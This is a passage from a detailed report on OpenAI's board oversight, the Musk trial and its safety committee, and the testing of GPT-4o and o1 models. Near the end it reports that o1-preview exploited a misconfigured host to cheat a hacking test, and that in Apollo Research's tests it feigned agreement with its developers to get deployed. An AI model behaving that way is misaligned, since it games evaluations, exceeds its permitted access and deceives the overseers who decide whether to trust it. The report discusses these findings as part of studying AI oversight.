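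None of the three is reported to have said that the board fired Altman because a particular model was dangerous, so their testimony supports WilmerHale on that point. But McCauley also said that doubts were growing about the nonprofit board's ability to oversee the business when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of OpenAI went further and reported that the directors had acted on allegations that Altman had misrepresented facts and deceived them about safety protocols.

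WilmerHale was probably right in the narrow sense that no product hazard set off the firing and the directors' main grievance was that they could not rely on Altman. But if Toner's account is true, their distrust extended to safety procedures. Nothing in the summary indicates this, and Murati's testimony would surprise anyone who knew only the published finding.

OpenAI contested this picture of Altman. He told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. When Molo confronted him with McCauley's account of a toxic culture of lying, he replied that he was not aware of it "in those words". He described the dispute as a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion, which is close to WilmerHale's description. OpenAI's lawyers also called Kolter, who testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that in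 his experience the company had not put profit first. Kolter could speak about OpenAI's later practice, but he was not a director when the disputed reviews took place.

Nearly everyone who testified about Altman's candour had something at stake. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the dispute, and Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Altman had the most to lose, since Musk was asking the court to remove him. Sutskever's memo is the hardest evidence to dismiss, because he wrote it before anyone had sued and while he still worked with Altman. It is good evidence of what the directors had been told in 2023, though it cannot prove that Sutskever was right. Within days of Altman's firing, Sutskever signed the letter calling for his return, and he later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

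### A verdict on timing

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict for OpenAI, finding that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the statute of limitations (the legal deadline for suing) barred both of his claims: that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. The jurors therefore did not rule on the merits of his complaint, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explained, or on whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach.

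The jury's verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Fortune reported her saying that there was so much evidence for the finding on timing that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk said he would appeal.

The jury found for OpenAI because the suit was filed too late, so it did not need to decide whether Murati or Altman gave the more accurate account of the safety review. The trial left sworn statements on both sides and no ruling on which were true.

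The jurors also could not compare the testimony with WilmerHale's conclusions. Musk's lawyers had asked the judge to exclude the review, arguing that it was hearsay, that it would prejudice the jury and that OpenAI had been selective in what it disclosed from confidential legal advice. Gonzalez Rogers granted most of their request in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026). She allowed witnesses to mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but barred the defence from telling jurors that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She also saw no basis for admitting OpenAI's press release about the results. She reasoned that if OpenAI used the investigation to bolster its case, the court would have to hold a "mini-trial" on the investigation itself. She did not rule that the review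 was bad, but she refused to let OpenAI rely on its authority in court without opening it to challenge, as the company had been able to do in public since March 2024.

### Findings without a report

OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full findings, and a written report may not exist. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the investigation had not produced one. This is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 account, which mentions briefings, findings and a summary but no report. Toner and McCauley seem to have assumed that a report existed when they complained in The Economist that it was being withheld.

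Companies normally keep the findings of internal investigations secret. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards like to use law firms for investigations because attorney-client privilege protects what the lawyers find. Privilege lets a client keep its communications with its lawyers confidential, even from an opponent in court. De Bretteville added that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest. In December 2023 it was still unclear whether WilmerHale would write a report at all, so the lack of one does not show that anything improper happened. Companies also have a clear reason to avoid a written report, since it could be leaked or demanded in a lawsuit.

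Some companies do publish such reviews. For example, Covington & Burling, another large law firm, released its civil rights audit of Starbucks after the company was accused of racial bias. Park thought OpenAI had a special reason to be open, because regulators were already looking at its partnership with Microsoft and silence would make it seem to have something to hide. The usual commercial argument for secrecy, that a company answers to its shareholders, is also weaker for OpenAI because its directors answered to a charitable mission on behalf of the public.

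OpenAI announced the lawyers' conclusions, including some that embarrassed the prior board, but withheld the facts behind them. This is less common than either full secrecy or full publication. There can be good reasons for it, since employees speak more freely when they don't expect their words to be published, and a detailed report might have exposed people who had complained about Altman. But OpenAI could have protected those people and still disclosed, for instance, whether the lawyers had looked into the DSB's reviews and what they concluded.

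The lack of a written report would also matter to the board itself. The five outside directors who joined in March 2024 or later that year had to supervise a chief executive whose candour their predecessors had doubted. If WilmerHale delivered its findings only in conversation, a new director who wanted to know what the lawyers had learned about GPT-4 Turbo would have had to ask Taylor or Summers what they remembered.

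## The Safety and Security Committee and its powers

OpenAI's nonprofit board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, two days after Toner and McCauley criticised Altman in The Economist. Altman was one of its first members. For almost 16 weeks, the committee could only make recommendations. In September 2024, Altman and the other employees left the committee, and the remaining directors gained the authority to delay a launch. OpenAI has not published the document that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders must infer them from a blog post, two versions of a safety policy and an agreement with a regulator.

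### The departures of May 2024

Earlier that month, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, had resigned. OpenAI had pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, according to CIO Dive. Leike wrote on X that OpenAI had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", and should have put far more effort into security, monitoring and preparing for its next models. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. On the day the board formed the SSC, Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic, a rival.

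An OpenAI spokesperson told CIO Dive that co-founder John Schulman would now lead alignment science, and that this work would be more effective within the research organisation than as a separate effort. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) misleadingly described the SSC as a new team with "the same charge" as Superalignment. Superalignment did research on controlling AI systems, whereas the SSC's job was to examine OpenAI's procedures and advise the board. A company could need both, and creating the committee did not bring back any of the researchers who had left.

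OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead the committee: Taylor, who chaired it, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. The other five members were Schulman, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of preparedness (Aleksander Madry), safety systems (Lilian Weng) and security (Matt Knight), all OpenAI employees. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company. Nakasone joined in June and Kolter in August.

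The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and propose improvements to the full board. OpenAI promised to announce the recommendations it adopted, but made no such promise about any the board rejected. The company had recently started training its next major model, so the review could still affect how OpenAI tested it.

The employees would be judging their own departments. Madry was responsible for the team that tested models for dangerous capabilities, and Altman decided whether to release them under the Preparedness Framework. Morris expected Altman's role on the committee to attract scrutiny. The arrangement was defensible for a short review of procedures, because people who run a process often know where it fails. It would have been a poor permanent check on launches, because most members would have been reviewing their own work or their boss's.

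### Altman's exit

The 90 days ended on 26 August. On 15 September the board signed a written consent, a formal decision made without a meeting, that set out the committee's authority. OpenAI announced the outcome the next day in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. OpenAI did not mention any departures in the announcement, but TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the company's technical and policy experts were stepping down.

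Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, inferred that the company wanted to address concerns about conflicts of interest. As a member of the SSC, Altman would have helped to assess his own decisions, and any director with doubts about management would have had to raise them in front of him. This mattered more at OpenAI than at most companies because the prior board had fired Altman over concerns about his candour. After September, four directors could discuss a launch among themselves before taking their concerns to him.

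Altman still had some influence over the process. He remained a director and could vote on anything that came to the full board, and the management he led would brief the committee on safety evaluations. OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments and the monitoring of released models, and "regular engagement" with its safety and security teams. Staff on those teams could alert the committee to something management had left out, if they felt able to speak freely. OpenAI did not say whether the committee could meet staff without their managers.

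The company described the new committee as independent, and none of its members was an employee, but some had a business interest in OpenAI's work. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from the campaign behind the 2025 open letter on OpenAI's restructuring, describes D'Angelo's chatbot platform, Poe, as a major OpenAI customer. If the SSC held back a new model, D'Angelo's company could lose a product to sell. This conflict is much weaker than Altman's, but it still gives D'Angelo a reason to favour a launch.

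### Advising, delaying and forbidding

According to OpenAI's description of the committee's new role, management briefs the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases, and the SSC, "along with the full board", oversees launches, with the authority to delay one "until safety concerns are addressed".

Suppose OpenAI plans to release Heron, the hypothetical model described earlier, on 1 March, but the SSC distrusts the tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the May 2024 rules, the committee could have advised the full board to wait, and the board could have ignored the advice. A power to delay lets the committee hold Heron back until staff repeat the tests, but it would need a power to forbid releases to block Heron even after the model had passed every test the Preparedness Framework required.

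An indefinite delay amounts to a ban, but a committee that can only delay has to identify a concern that someone could address. OpenAI did not say who decides when that concern has been addressed. If Altman thought the new tests had settled the matter and Kolter did not, either could cite the published sentence in support.

The words "along with the full board" are also ambiguous. If they mean either body can delay a launch, the SSC's four members are enough. If the two must act together, those four would need support from other directors on a board that had nine members in September 2024 and ten from January 2025, including Altman. Five months later, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) omitted the phrase and stated that the SSC "has the authority to delay a release". This suggests that the committee can act alone, although OpenAI may just have been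 shortening its earlier account.

The best evidence that the SSC could forbid a release comes from the end of the period. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded in an agreement with OpenAI about the restructuring that the SSC "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release, even one that the company's risk thresholds would allow. Soon afterwards, Fortune (2025) described the SSC as a four-person panel that could stop OpenAI from releasing systems it found unsafe. The word "has" implies that the power already existed. However, the Attorney General was relying on what OpenAI had told him, and the only words he quoted from the board's written consent concern "overseeing and reviewing" safety processes, which is a weaker power.

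No public dispute has tested whether management can refuse the committee's request for a delay. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had "formally requested" delays and had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript.

### The board's role in the Preparedness Framework

The decision-making rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) do not mention the committee's power to delay, which the company had announced seven months before it issued the framework in April. Under those rules, the SSC has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from management. The power to reverse a decision or order a different course belongs to the board.

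OpenAI took this passage almost word for word from the December 2023 version, which gave all of these powers to the full board. In 2025 OpenAI put the SSC in the sentence about reviewing decisions but left the board in the sentence about reversing them. On a literal reading, the committee could demand every test result for Heron and conclude that management's decision to release it was wrong, but would then have to persuade other directors to stop the launch, since its four members were a minority of the board.

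The directors also lost some entitlements they had under the 2023 decision-making rules. The 2025 rules no longer guarantee them monthly reports, copies of cases sent to management or consultation on appointments to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The new rules also omit the board's rights to change how often it received the reports and to request an audit of the test results and safeguards by qualified outsiders. Outside testing now depends on whether OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it.

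Directors who have to ask for information must first know that it exists. They could learn of a sudden improvement in a model's hacking skills from a routine monthly report before anyone thought to raise it with them. OpenAI had promised the SSC regular reports in September 2024 and may well have sent them, so the change in the rules does not prove that the SSC saw less. But after the change, the promise rested on a blog post rather than on the policy staff follow when preparing a launch.

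Management's own role hardly changed. In 2023 OpenAI called the chief executive or a delegate the "default decision-maker", and in 2025 it made the same people responsible for "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. Management had the final decision under both sets of rules, though the 2025 wording sounds stronger. The public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains that the SAG advises and management decides, but omits the SSC.

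### Four directors with other jobs

The board's written consent of 15 September 2024 is the closest thing the SSC has to a charter. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to release it. Without the text, outsiders don't know which launches count as major, whether the committee votes by majority, or what happens if management disagrees with it.

The campaign also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. All of its members serve part-time. Kolter, for instance, runs a university department, and D'Angelo runs a technology company. The charity made its first full-time hires in March 2026, so the SSC had no full-time employees on the charity's payroll in 2024 or 2025. Anyone who helped the directors read safety evaluations was probably either an adviser or an employee of the business the directors were overseeing. OpenAI has not announced a budget for the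 committee.

Asked at the 2026 trial whether the charity had staff for AI safety research, Taylor answered that research was a job for the business, which he said "ensures safety", and called the charity a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this overlooks the charity's duty to supervise the business. Taylor had a point about research, because directors can supervise the business without doing research themselves. But they need someone who has time to check its work and doesn't report to its managers.

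Outside advisers could fill some of this gap. In May 2024 OpenAI said it would consult safety, security and technical experts to support the committee, and it named two former cybersecurity officials, John Carlin and Rob Joyce, who was already advising the company on security. Their known expertise was in computer security rather than AI safety. When OpenAI announced the new committee in September, it did not mention either man or say whether the four directors could choose and pay advisers themselves. If they could not, Kolter would have had to ask management to arrange any independent repeat of the tests on Heron.

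### The recommendations

In September 2024, OpenAI said it was adopting the Safety and Security Committee's recommendations in five areas. Its announcement combined finished work, new promises and ideas the company was only considering.

| Area | Item | Status in September 2024 | Known position by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent governance | Oversight committee without employees | Done with the announcement | In place, with Kolter as chair |
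| Independent governance | Briefings and regular reports for the committee | Newly promised | No published schedule |
| Security | Tighter separation of internal information; more round-the-clock security staff | Already under way | Access controls and penetration tests described in February 2025; no staffing figures |
| Security | Centre for sharing information about threats across the industry | To be explored | Absent from the February 2025 progress report |
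| Transparency | System cards | Already done | Continued for o1, Sora, Operator and other releases |
| Transparency | More ways to explain safety work | To be explored | April 2025 promise to publish the reasoning behind major launch decisions |
| Outside collaboration | Agreements with the US and UK AI safety institutes | Already done | Institutes tested o1-preview and o1 |
| Outside collaboration | Research with Los Alamos National Laboratory | Already under way | Partnership listed in February 2025 |
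| Outside collaboration | More independent testing | Some partnerships under way; more to be explored | Work with METR and Apollo Research; outside tests at OpenAI's discretion |
| Outside collaboration | Leading a push for industry-wide safety standards | Newly promised | Best practices published through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum |
| Unified framework | Reorganisation of research, safety and policy teams | Already done | No later details |
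| Unified framework | Integrated framework with launch criteria approved by the SSC | Newly promised | New Preparedness Framework in April 2025; no mention of SSC approval in the announcement |

The proposed information-sharing centre would have allowed AI companies to warn one another about cyberattacks. OpenAI committed only to "carefully evaluating" the idea. In its February 2025 progress report, OpenAI described sharing intelligence about threats with governments and other companies but did not mention a centre, though this does not show that it had abandoned the idea.

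Outside testing made more visible progress, although part of it began before the committee reported. OpenAI announced its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute on 29 August 2024, more than two weeks before it published the recommendations. That December it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models, and by February 2025 it was also working with METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models. OpenAI took a much larger step after the restructuring. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, it began a pilot in which four outside groups assessed its models and safeguards in a secure on-site environment. OpenAI may have developed the pilot from the 2024 recommendation, but two years had passed and the company had other reasons to invite scrutiny by then.

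Of OpenAI's promises, the integrated framework mattered most for the committee's power. The SSC was to approve a framework with "clearly defined success criteria" for launches, so the directors would have helped set the standard before they faced the pressure of a finished model and a launch date. The new Preparedness Framework of April 2025 partly matches this description because it links risk thresholds to safeguard and security requirements, but OpenAI did not present it as the promised framework. Under its rules for later updates, the SAG reviews each proposed change and management decides, without needing separate approval from the SSC.

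In 2026, OpenAI referred to a "Safety & Security Framework" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy it uses to comply with Californian and European AI laws. The name resembles the one in the 2024 promise, but OpenAI described this document as a way of meeting a European code of practice. It is not evidence that the SSC had approved any launch criteria before October 2025.

OpenAI adopted these recommendations and credited them to the SSC. The written consent is stronger evidence than the blog post that the board gave the committee new authority. The most important change came in September 2024, when the committee went from advising the board to being able to delay a launch, at least together with the rest of the board. Its members were then four directors who did not work for OpenAI.

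Most of the other items are weak evidence of the committee's influence. OpenAI already published system cards and had agreements with the safety institutes. The company also mixed the committee's proposals with "enhancements we have made", so readers can't tell which the directors asked for and which staff had planned anyway.

The recommendations are not evidence that directors overruled management. Altman, the chief executive, and other employees sat on the committee during its review, and the board, which included Altman, consented unanimously. The reform could still constrain him later, but as of September 2024 nobody had tried to use it against his wishes.

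### Self-oversight and its critics

Before the SSC existed, Toner and McCauley argued that self-regulation by AI companies "will end up unenforceable" without external oversight. TIME cited their argument when Altman left the committee. The reform did not add external oversight, because the board chooses the committee's members as well as its own. If the SSC approved Heron after a careless review, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could in principle enforce the directors' duties to the public, but only if they learned that the review had been careless.

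The two former directors wanted governments to regulate AI companies. Altman had called for regulation himself, but OpenAI lobbied against a California bill that would have required developers to follow safety protocols. More than 30 current and former employees publicly supported the bill.

OpenAI responded by making the committee independent of management and offering more outside testing. The testing partly meets the objection, because an evaluator from a government institute can contradict the company's staff, but OpenAI still decided when such tests were necessary. There is also a good case for a committee like the SSC even under strict regulation, since its members can see confidential results before a launch and act within days, while a regulator may learn of the same problem only after the public does.

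Christiano, who joined the SSC in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that both OpenAI and its competitors should be judged by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The public can't yet verify the committee's powers, because the written consent that defines them has not been published.

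## GPT-4o, voice mode and o1: the launches of 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, fifteen days before its board created the Safety and Security Committee. In June, while the committee could still only give advice, OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's voice mode. It released its next major model, o1-preview, on 12 September, three days before the committee gained its new authority.

### A week to test GPT-4o

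GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had published the previous December. Staff compressed the framework's tests into a single week, The Washington Post reported in July 2024. Three people told the Post anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had already set. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

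A representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team told the Washington Post that a week had been enough to complete GPT-4o's safety tests, but that the timing had been tight and this was "not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

The team had expected the problem, and in April its representative agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that it would have little time to review the results.

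The fallback plan was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But it could work only if a week of testing revealed any problem and reviewers in a hurry recognised it.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a harsher account in Fortune, in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. Their sources said the safety teams had nine days, worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier models at their request, over the objections of commercial teams, but this time she told them the date could not move. One source said that by launch day staff had not finished or verified all the safety testing, though their preliminary view was that the model was safe to release.

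This last claim seems to conflict with the Preparedness representative's statement that the team had enough time to complete its evaluations. Both could be true if the team finished the framework's tests while other checks were still under way. That might also explain why one article mentions a week and the other nine days.

The sources said the rush was meant to take attention away from Google's annual developer conference, which was due to open on 14 May. OpenAI scheduled its own event for the day before. The company responded that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. The timing favours the sources' explanation, particularly since staff who asked for more time could not get it.

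OpenAI published the test results on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rated the model low risk in three of the framework's four categories. The model failed all 100 attempts at a task that involved copying itself and acquiring resources, and solved only 1% of professional-level hacking challenges. Those results were so far from dangerous that a second week of testing would probably not have changed the ratings. The Post reported that employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed to see the new safety procedure treated as an afterthought. The same haste would matter much more if a model's results were close to the limit.

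### The dispute over persuasion

Persuasion was GPT-4o's only borderline risk category. OpenAI compared political articles and chatbots produced with the model against articles by professional writers, and measured how far each shifted people's opinions. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writing in three of twelve comparisons, which put GPT-4o slightly above the threshold for medium risk. OpenAI also tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Conversations with GPT-4o had 65% of the persuasive effect of conversations with a human, so it rated the voice as low risk.

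According to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher at OpenAI found after the launch that the model seemed to exceed the company's persuasion threshold, and told colleagues that it might deserve a high rating. If the researcher was right, OpenAI had released a model that its own rules required it to hold back until it had reduced the risk to medium.

OpenAI replied that a methodological flaw in the later tests had produced the higher ratings, and that GPT-4o's actual risk was medium. Kahn and colleagues do not describe the flaw. They also do not say when the researcher raised the concern, so it is unclear whether OpenAI knew of the finding when it published the medium rating in August.

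The company may well have been right. Persuasion is difficult to evaluate before a model's release, as an outside AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) when OpenAI later downgraded the category in its framework. Two competent teams could easily get different answers. OpenAI's other argument was weaker. It told Axios (*OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit*, 2024) that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely, and that this confirmed its confidence in the rating. But people who have been talked into a false belief by a chatbot don't usually know that anything has gone wrong, so they would not report it.

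The Wall Street Journal had published parts of the story a few days before Fortune, in an article that also described employees' complaints about hurried launches and inadequate testing, according to Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. Fortune said multiple sources had confirmed aspects of the timeline, but the detailed account of the persuasion finding seems to come from one person.

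### Where the directors were in May 2024

The nonprofit board had the power to stop GPT-4o but hardly any time to use it, because the directors came after the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in the process and the SAG was already rushed. The monthly reports promised to the board would not necessarily have helped, since OpenAI could finish a week of tests and launch the model between reports.

Neither the Post nor Fortune reported that any director asked for more testing or heard about the later persuasion result. Murati, a manager rather than a director, is the most senior person either article describes as involved in the argument over testing time. Altman was also a director, but he could hardly independently check a decision that he or his delegate made.

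Held told the Post that OpenAI would allow more time for testing in future, and the Preparedness representative said that staff were "rethinking our whole way of doing it". The SSC was then in the middle of its 90-day review, and GPT-4o's hurried tests were an obvious subject for it, but OpenAI did not link the promise to the committee. The recommendations OpenAI published in September set no minimum period for testing a model.

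### Voice mode arrives late

At the May event, OpenAI employees also talked aloud with GPT-4o, which replied almost instantly. OpenAI first released the model to the public without this feature. Held told the Post that the company had initially left out some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

OpenAI planned to give the new voice mode to a small group of paying ChatGPT customers in late June. On 25 June it announced that it needed another month to "reach our bar to launch", in a post quoted by 9to5Google (2024). It said it was, for example, improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content. It was also working on the user experience and preparing its computers to serve millions of people without slowing the conversation. The rest of its paying customers would have to wait until the autumn.

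OpenAI did not say whether it would have delayed the feature for the safety work alone. A shortage of computing capacity might have forced a delay anyway, and citing safety makes a company look better.

The voice mode still needed safety work, however. According to OpenAI, outside testers were still testing it on iPhones in late June. Testing had shown that GPT-4o would occasionally imitate the person speaking to it. In one recording, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. A criminal could use this ability to impersonate someone on the phone. OpenAI restricted the model to a few preset voices and added a separate program that monitors the model's audio in real time and cuts off any other voice.

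Other safeguards also improved between an early version of the model and the one OpenAI deployed. The deployed GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 98% of cases, up from 83%. Its accuracy in handling questions about sensitive traits, such as a speaker's accent or intelligence, rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI did not say how much of this progress it made during the extra month, but a delay for safety ought to produce improvements of this kind.

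In a statement carried by Bloomberg (2024), the company said "we" had decided that the feature needed more time, and did not mention the board or the four-week-old SSC. The committee's membership makes it harder to tell who deserves credit for the delay, because two of its members at the time, Madry and Weng, ran safety teams and might have argued for a delay as part of their ordinary jobs. If one of them did, that would be evidence of a manager's influence, not of a decision by the directors, even though the manager sat on the committee.

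Kolter testified in 2026 that the SSC had formally requested delays, but he did not join the board until August 2024, so he was more likely describing later launches.

The postponement shows that OpenAI was willing to miss a deadline, at least partly for safety reasons, before any committee had the authority to require a delay. This deadline was also easier to miss than GPT-4o's, because only a small group of customers was about to receive the feature and OpenAI had already had its publicity in May.

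The voice feature had reached ChatGPT by early October, and on 1 October OpenAI offered the same technology to other companies. In a demonstration, an AI agent phoned a fictional sweet shop and ordered 400 chocolate-covered strawberries. Axios reported that journalists were more interested in how OpenAI would stop fraudsters from making such calls. The company said it was not adding a watermark, a hidden signal that would let others detect its AI voices. It would rely on its terms of service, which forbid spam and fraud and require developers to tell people they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious.

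The SSC could have used its new authority to ask for a watermark before other companies got the technology, but Axios does not report that the committee did so or even reviewed the product.

### o1-preview and the limits of a medium rating

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Both write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This time OpenAI published the system card on launch day.

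The ratings in that card, by OpenAI (2024), differ from GPT-4o's in one important respect:

| Risk category | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| Biological and other weapons | Low | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium (borderline) | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |
| Overall | Medium | Medium |

OpenAI takes a model's overall rating from its worst category, so it rated both models medium. The higher weapons rating meant that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the danger limited because experts already know a great deal, and beginners would still lack the laboratory skills that a chatbot can't supply. But it also thought the result might be an early sign of what later models could do.

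A medium rating was still low enough for release. To be cautious, the SAG gave o1-preview the same rating before and after safeguards, so the release did not depend on the safeguards working. A director who wanted to stop the launch could not have said that the model exceeded a threshold, and would have had to argue that the tests were inadequate or had revealed something the ratings did not capture.

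In one hacking exercise, o1-preview had to break into a program on another computer, but the program failed to start. The model searched the network and found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the system running the test. It used that access to start a new copy of the exercise with a command that printed the answer. OpenAI judged the behaviour benign but acknowledged that it contained elements of power seeking, since the model had gathered more resources when it could not reach its goal in the intended way.

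The outside evaluator Apollo Research placed o1-preview in artificial situations where its assigned goal conflicted with its developers' wishes. The model sometimes pretended to share those wishes so that the developers would deploy it. Apollo did not believe the model could cause a catastrophe in this way, but said existing tests could not rule it out. It recommended monitoring the model's reasoning when people used it for high-stakes tasks such as automated AI research.

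METR, another outside evaluator, received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and the version named o1-preview on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the launch. The models did no better than the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on METR's main set of tasks. But small adjustments to the software around them substantially improved their results, and METR could not say with confidence how capable they might become with more work.

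None of these findings required OpenAI to hold the model back, and o1-preview was safer than GPT-4o in some ways. On OpenAI's harder test of harmful requests, it avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. A careful director could have approved the release after reading all the results.

### The pressure to release o1

Many employees thought o1 was not ready, according to Kahn and colleagues. A source told them that Altman had pushed to turn it into a product almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it, largely to impress investors. OpenAI was then trying to raise up to $7 billion at a $150 billion valuation. Many of the teams under Murati objected but lost the argument. Some staff considered the model too inconsistent, and some thought it wasn't safe enough. The group that normally refines a model's answers before launch was still working on o1 more than two weeks after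 its release.

The system card does not resolve these objections, because a model can stay below every catastrophic-risk threshold and still be unfinished. However, much of this account comes from a single anonymous source, who may have belonged to the losing side. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of the article's characterisations but did not specify which.

OpenAI's direct response on o1 was a joint statement from two members of the SSC, Kolter and Nakasone. They said that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered the model safely. Kolter was well qualified to judge, so his opinion is worth more than a spokesperson's. But in the passages that Fortune and Axios quoted, the two directors did not say whether they had known of the staff's objections or whether the committee had asked for any changes. They had also publicly defended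 the company in a dispute with some of its employees, so an employee with doubts about the next model might hesitate to raise them with either man.

### When the committee reviewed o1

OpenAI disclosed the SSC's review of o1 on 16 September, four days after the launch, in the same announcement that made the committee independent. According to OpenAI, the committee had examined the safety and security criteria for launching o1 and the results of the safety evaluations. The full board had also reviewed the safety assessment. This was the first launch the committee is known to have reviewed.

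OpenAI did not give the date of the review. If it took place before 12 September, Altman was still a member of the committee, which could only make recommendations. According to Fortune, he was also pressing hardest for the release. If the review came later, it was too late to affect o1-preview, though it could still have influenced the full version of o1, whose system card OpenAI (2024) updated on 5 December. In either case, o1-preview did not test the committee in its later form.

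The announcement gives no sign that the review changed the release. OpenAI did not mention any delay, extra test or new safeguard requested by the committee. It had good reason to mention one, because it was trying to persuade the public that the committee mattered, and a launch improved by the directors would have been its best evidence.

Murati, who had slowed earlier launches, announced her resignation on 25 September. Her spokesperson denied that the rush to release models had anything to do with it. Altman told staff that he would oversee the technical employees himself for the time being. Murati had sometimes sided with the safety teams against the commercial teams. Without her, safety teams that wanted more time would have to persuade Altman or get the attention of four part-time directors.

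### How to class the three launches

| Launch | What happened | OpenAI's explanation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May | Released on schedule after about a week of framework tests | The model passed a deliberate safety process | No change (absent) |
| Voice mode, planned for late June | Test release postponed by a month | Content refusals, user experience and computing capacity | Uncredited |
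| o1-preview, 12 September | Released over staff objections; reviewed by the SSC | Rigorous evaluations and safeguards | No change (absent) |

Voice mode counts as uncredited because the full board could have ordered a delay under the Preparedness Framework, even though the SSC could only recommend one. A June 2024 board minute recording such an order would make it a credited change. Without one, the evidence that the directors were involved is no better than for GPT-4o.

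For o1-preview, OpenAI credited the SSC only with a review. Classifying the committee's role as only a review would be wrong if the directors obtained an extra, undisclosed test before the launch.

OpenAI's promise to allow more time for testing is a second uncredited change, but a weak one, because the company did not say how much time. METR's access to o1 two months later suggests that the schedule was still tight. METR had about two weeks with the o1 models, including only six days with o1-preview.

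## Shorter testing, a withdrawn update and a delayed open model: the launches of 2025

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began 2025 with the authority to delay a launch. No committee had that authority when OpenAI rushed GPT-4o through testing. Over the next ten months, the company gave the SSC several occasions to use it.

### Days instead of months

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its testers only days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a new reasoning model. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

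After OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o, a spokesperson promised more time for testing, but the Financial Times' sources said the time had become shorter.

They also complained about what OpenAI was testing. Testing a model as customers receive it shows what an ordinary user could get from it. To learn what a determined attacker could get, testers can fine-tune the model (train it further on specialist material such as virology) and test it again. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI mentioned a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

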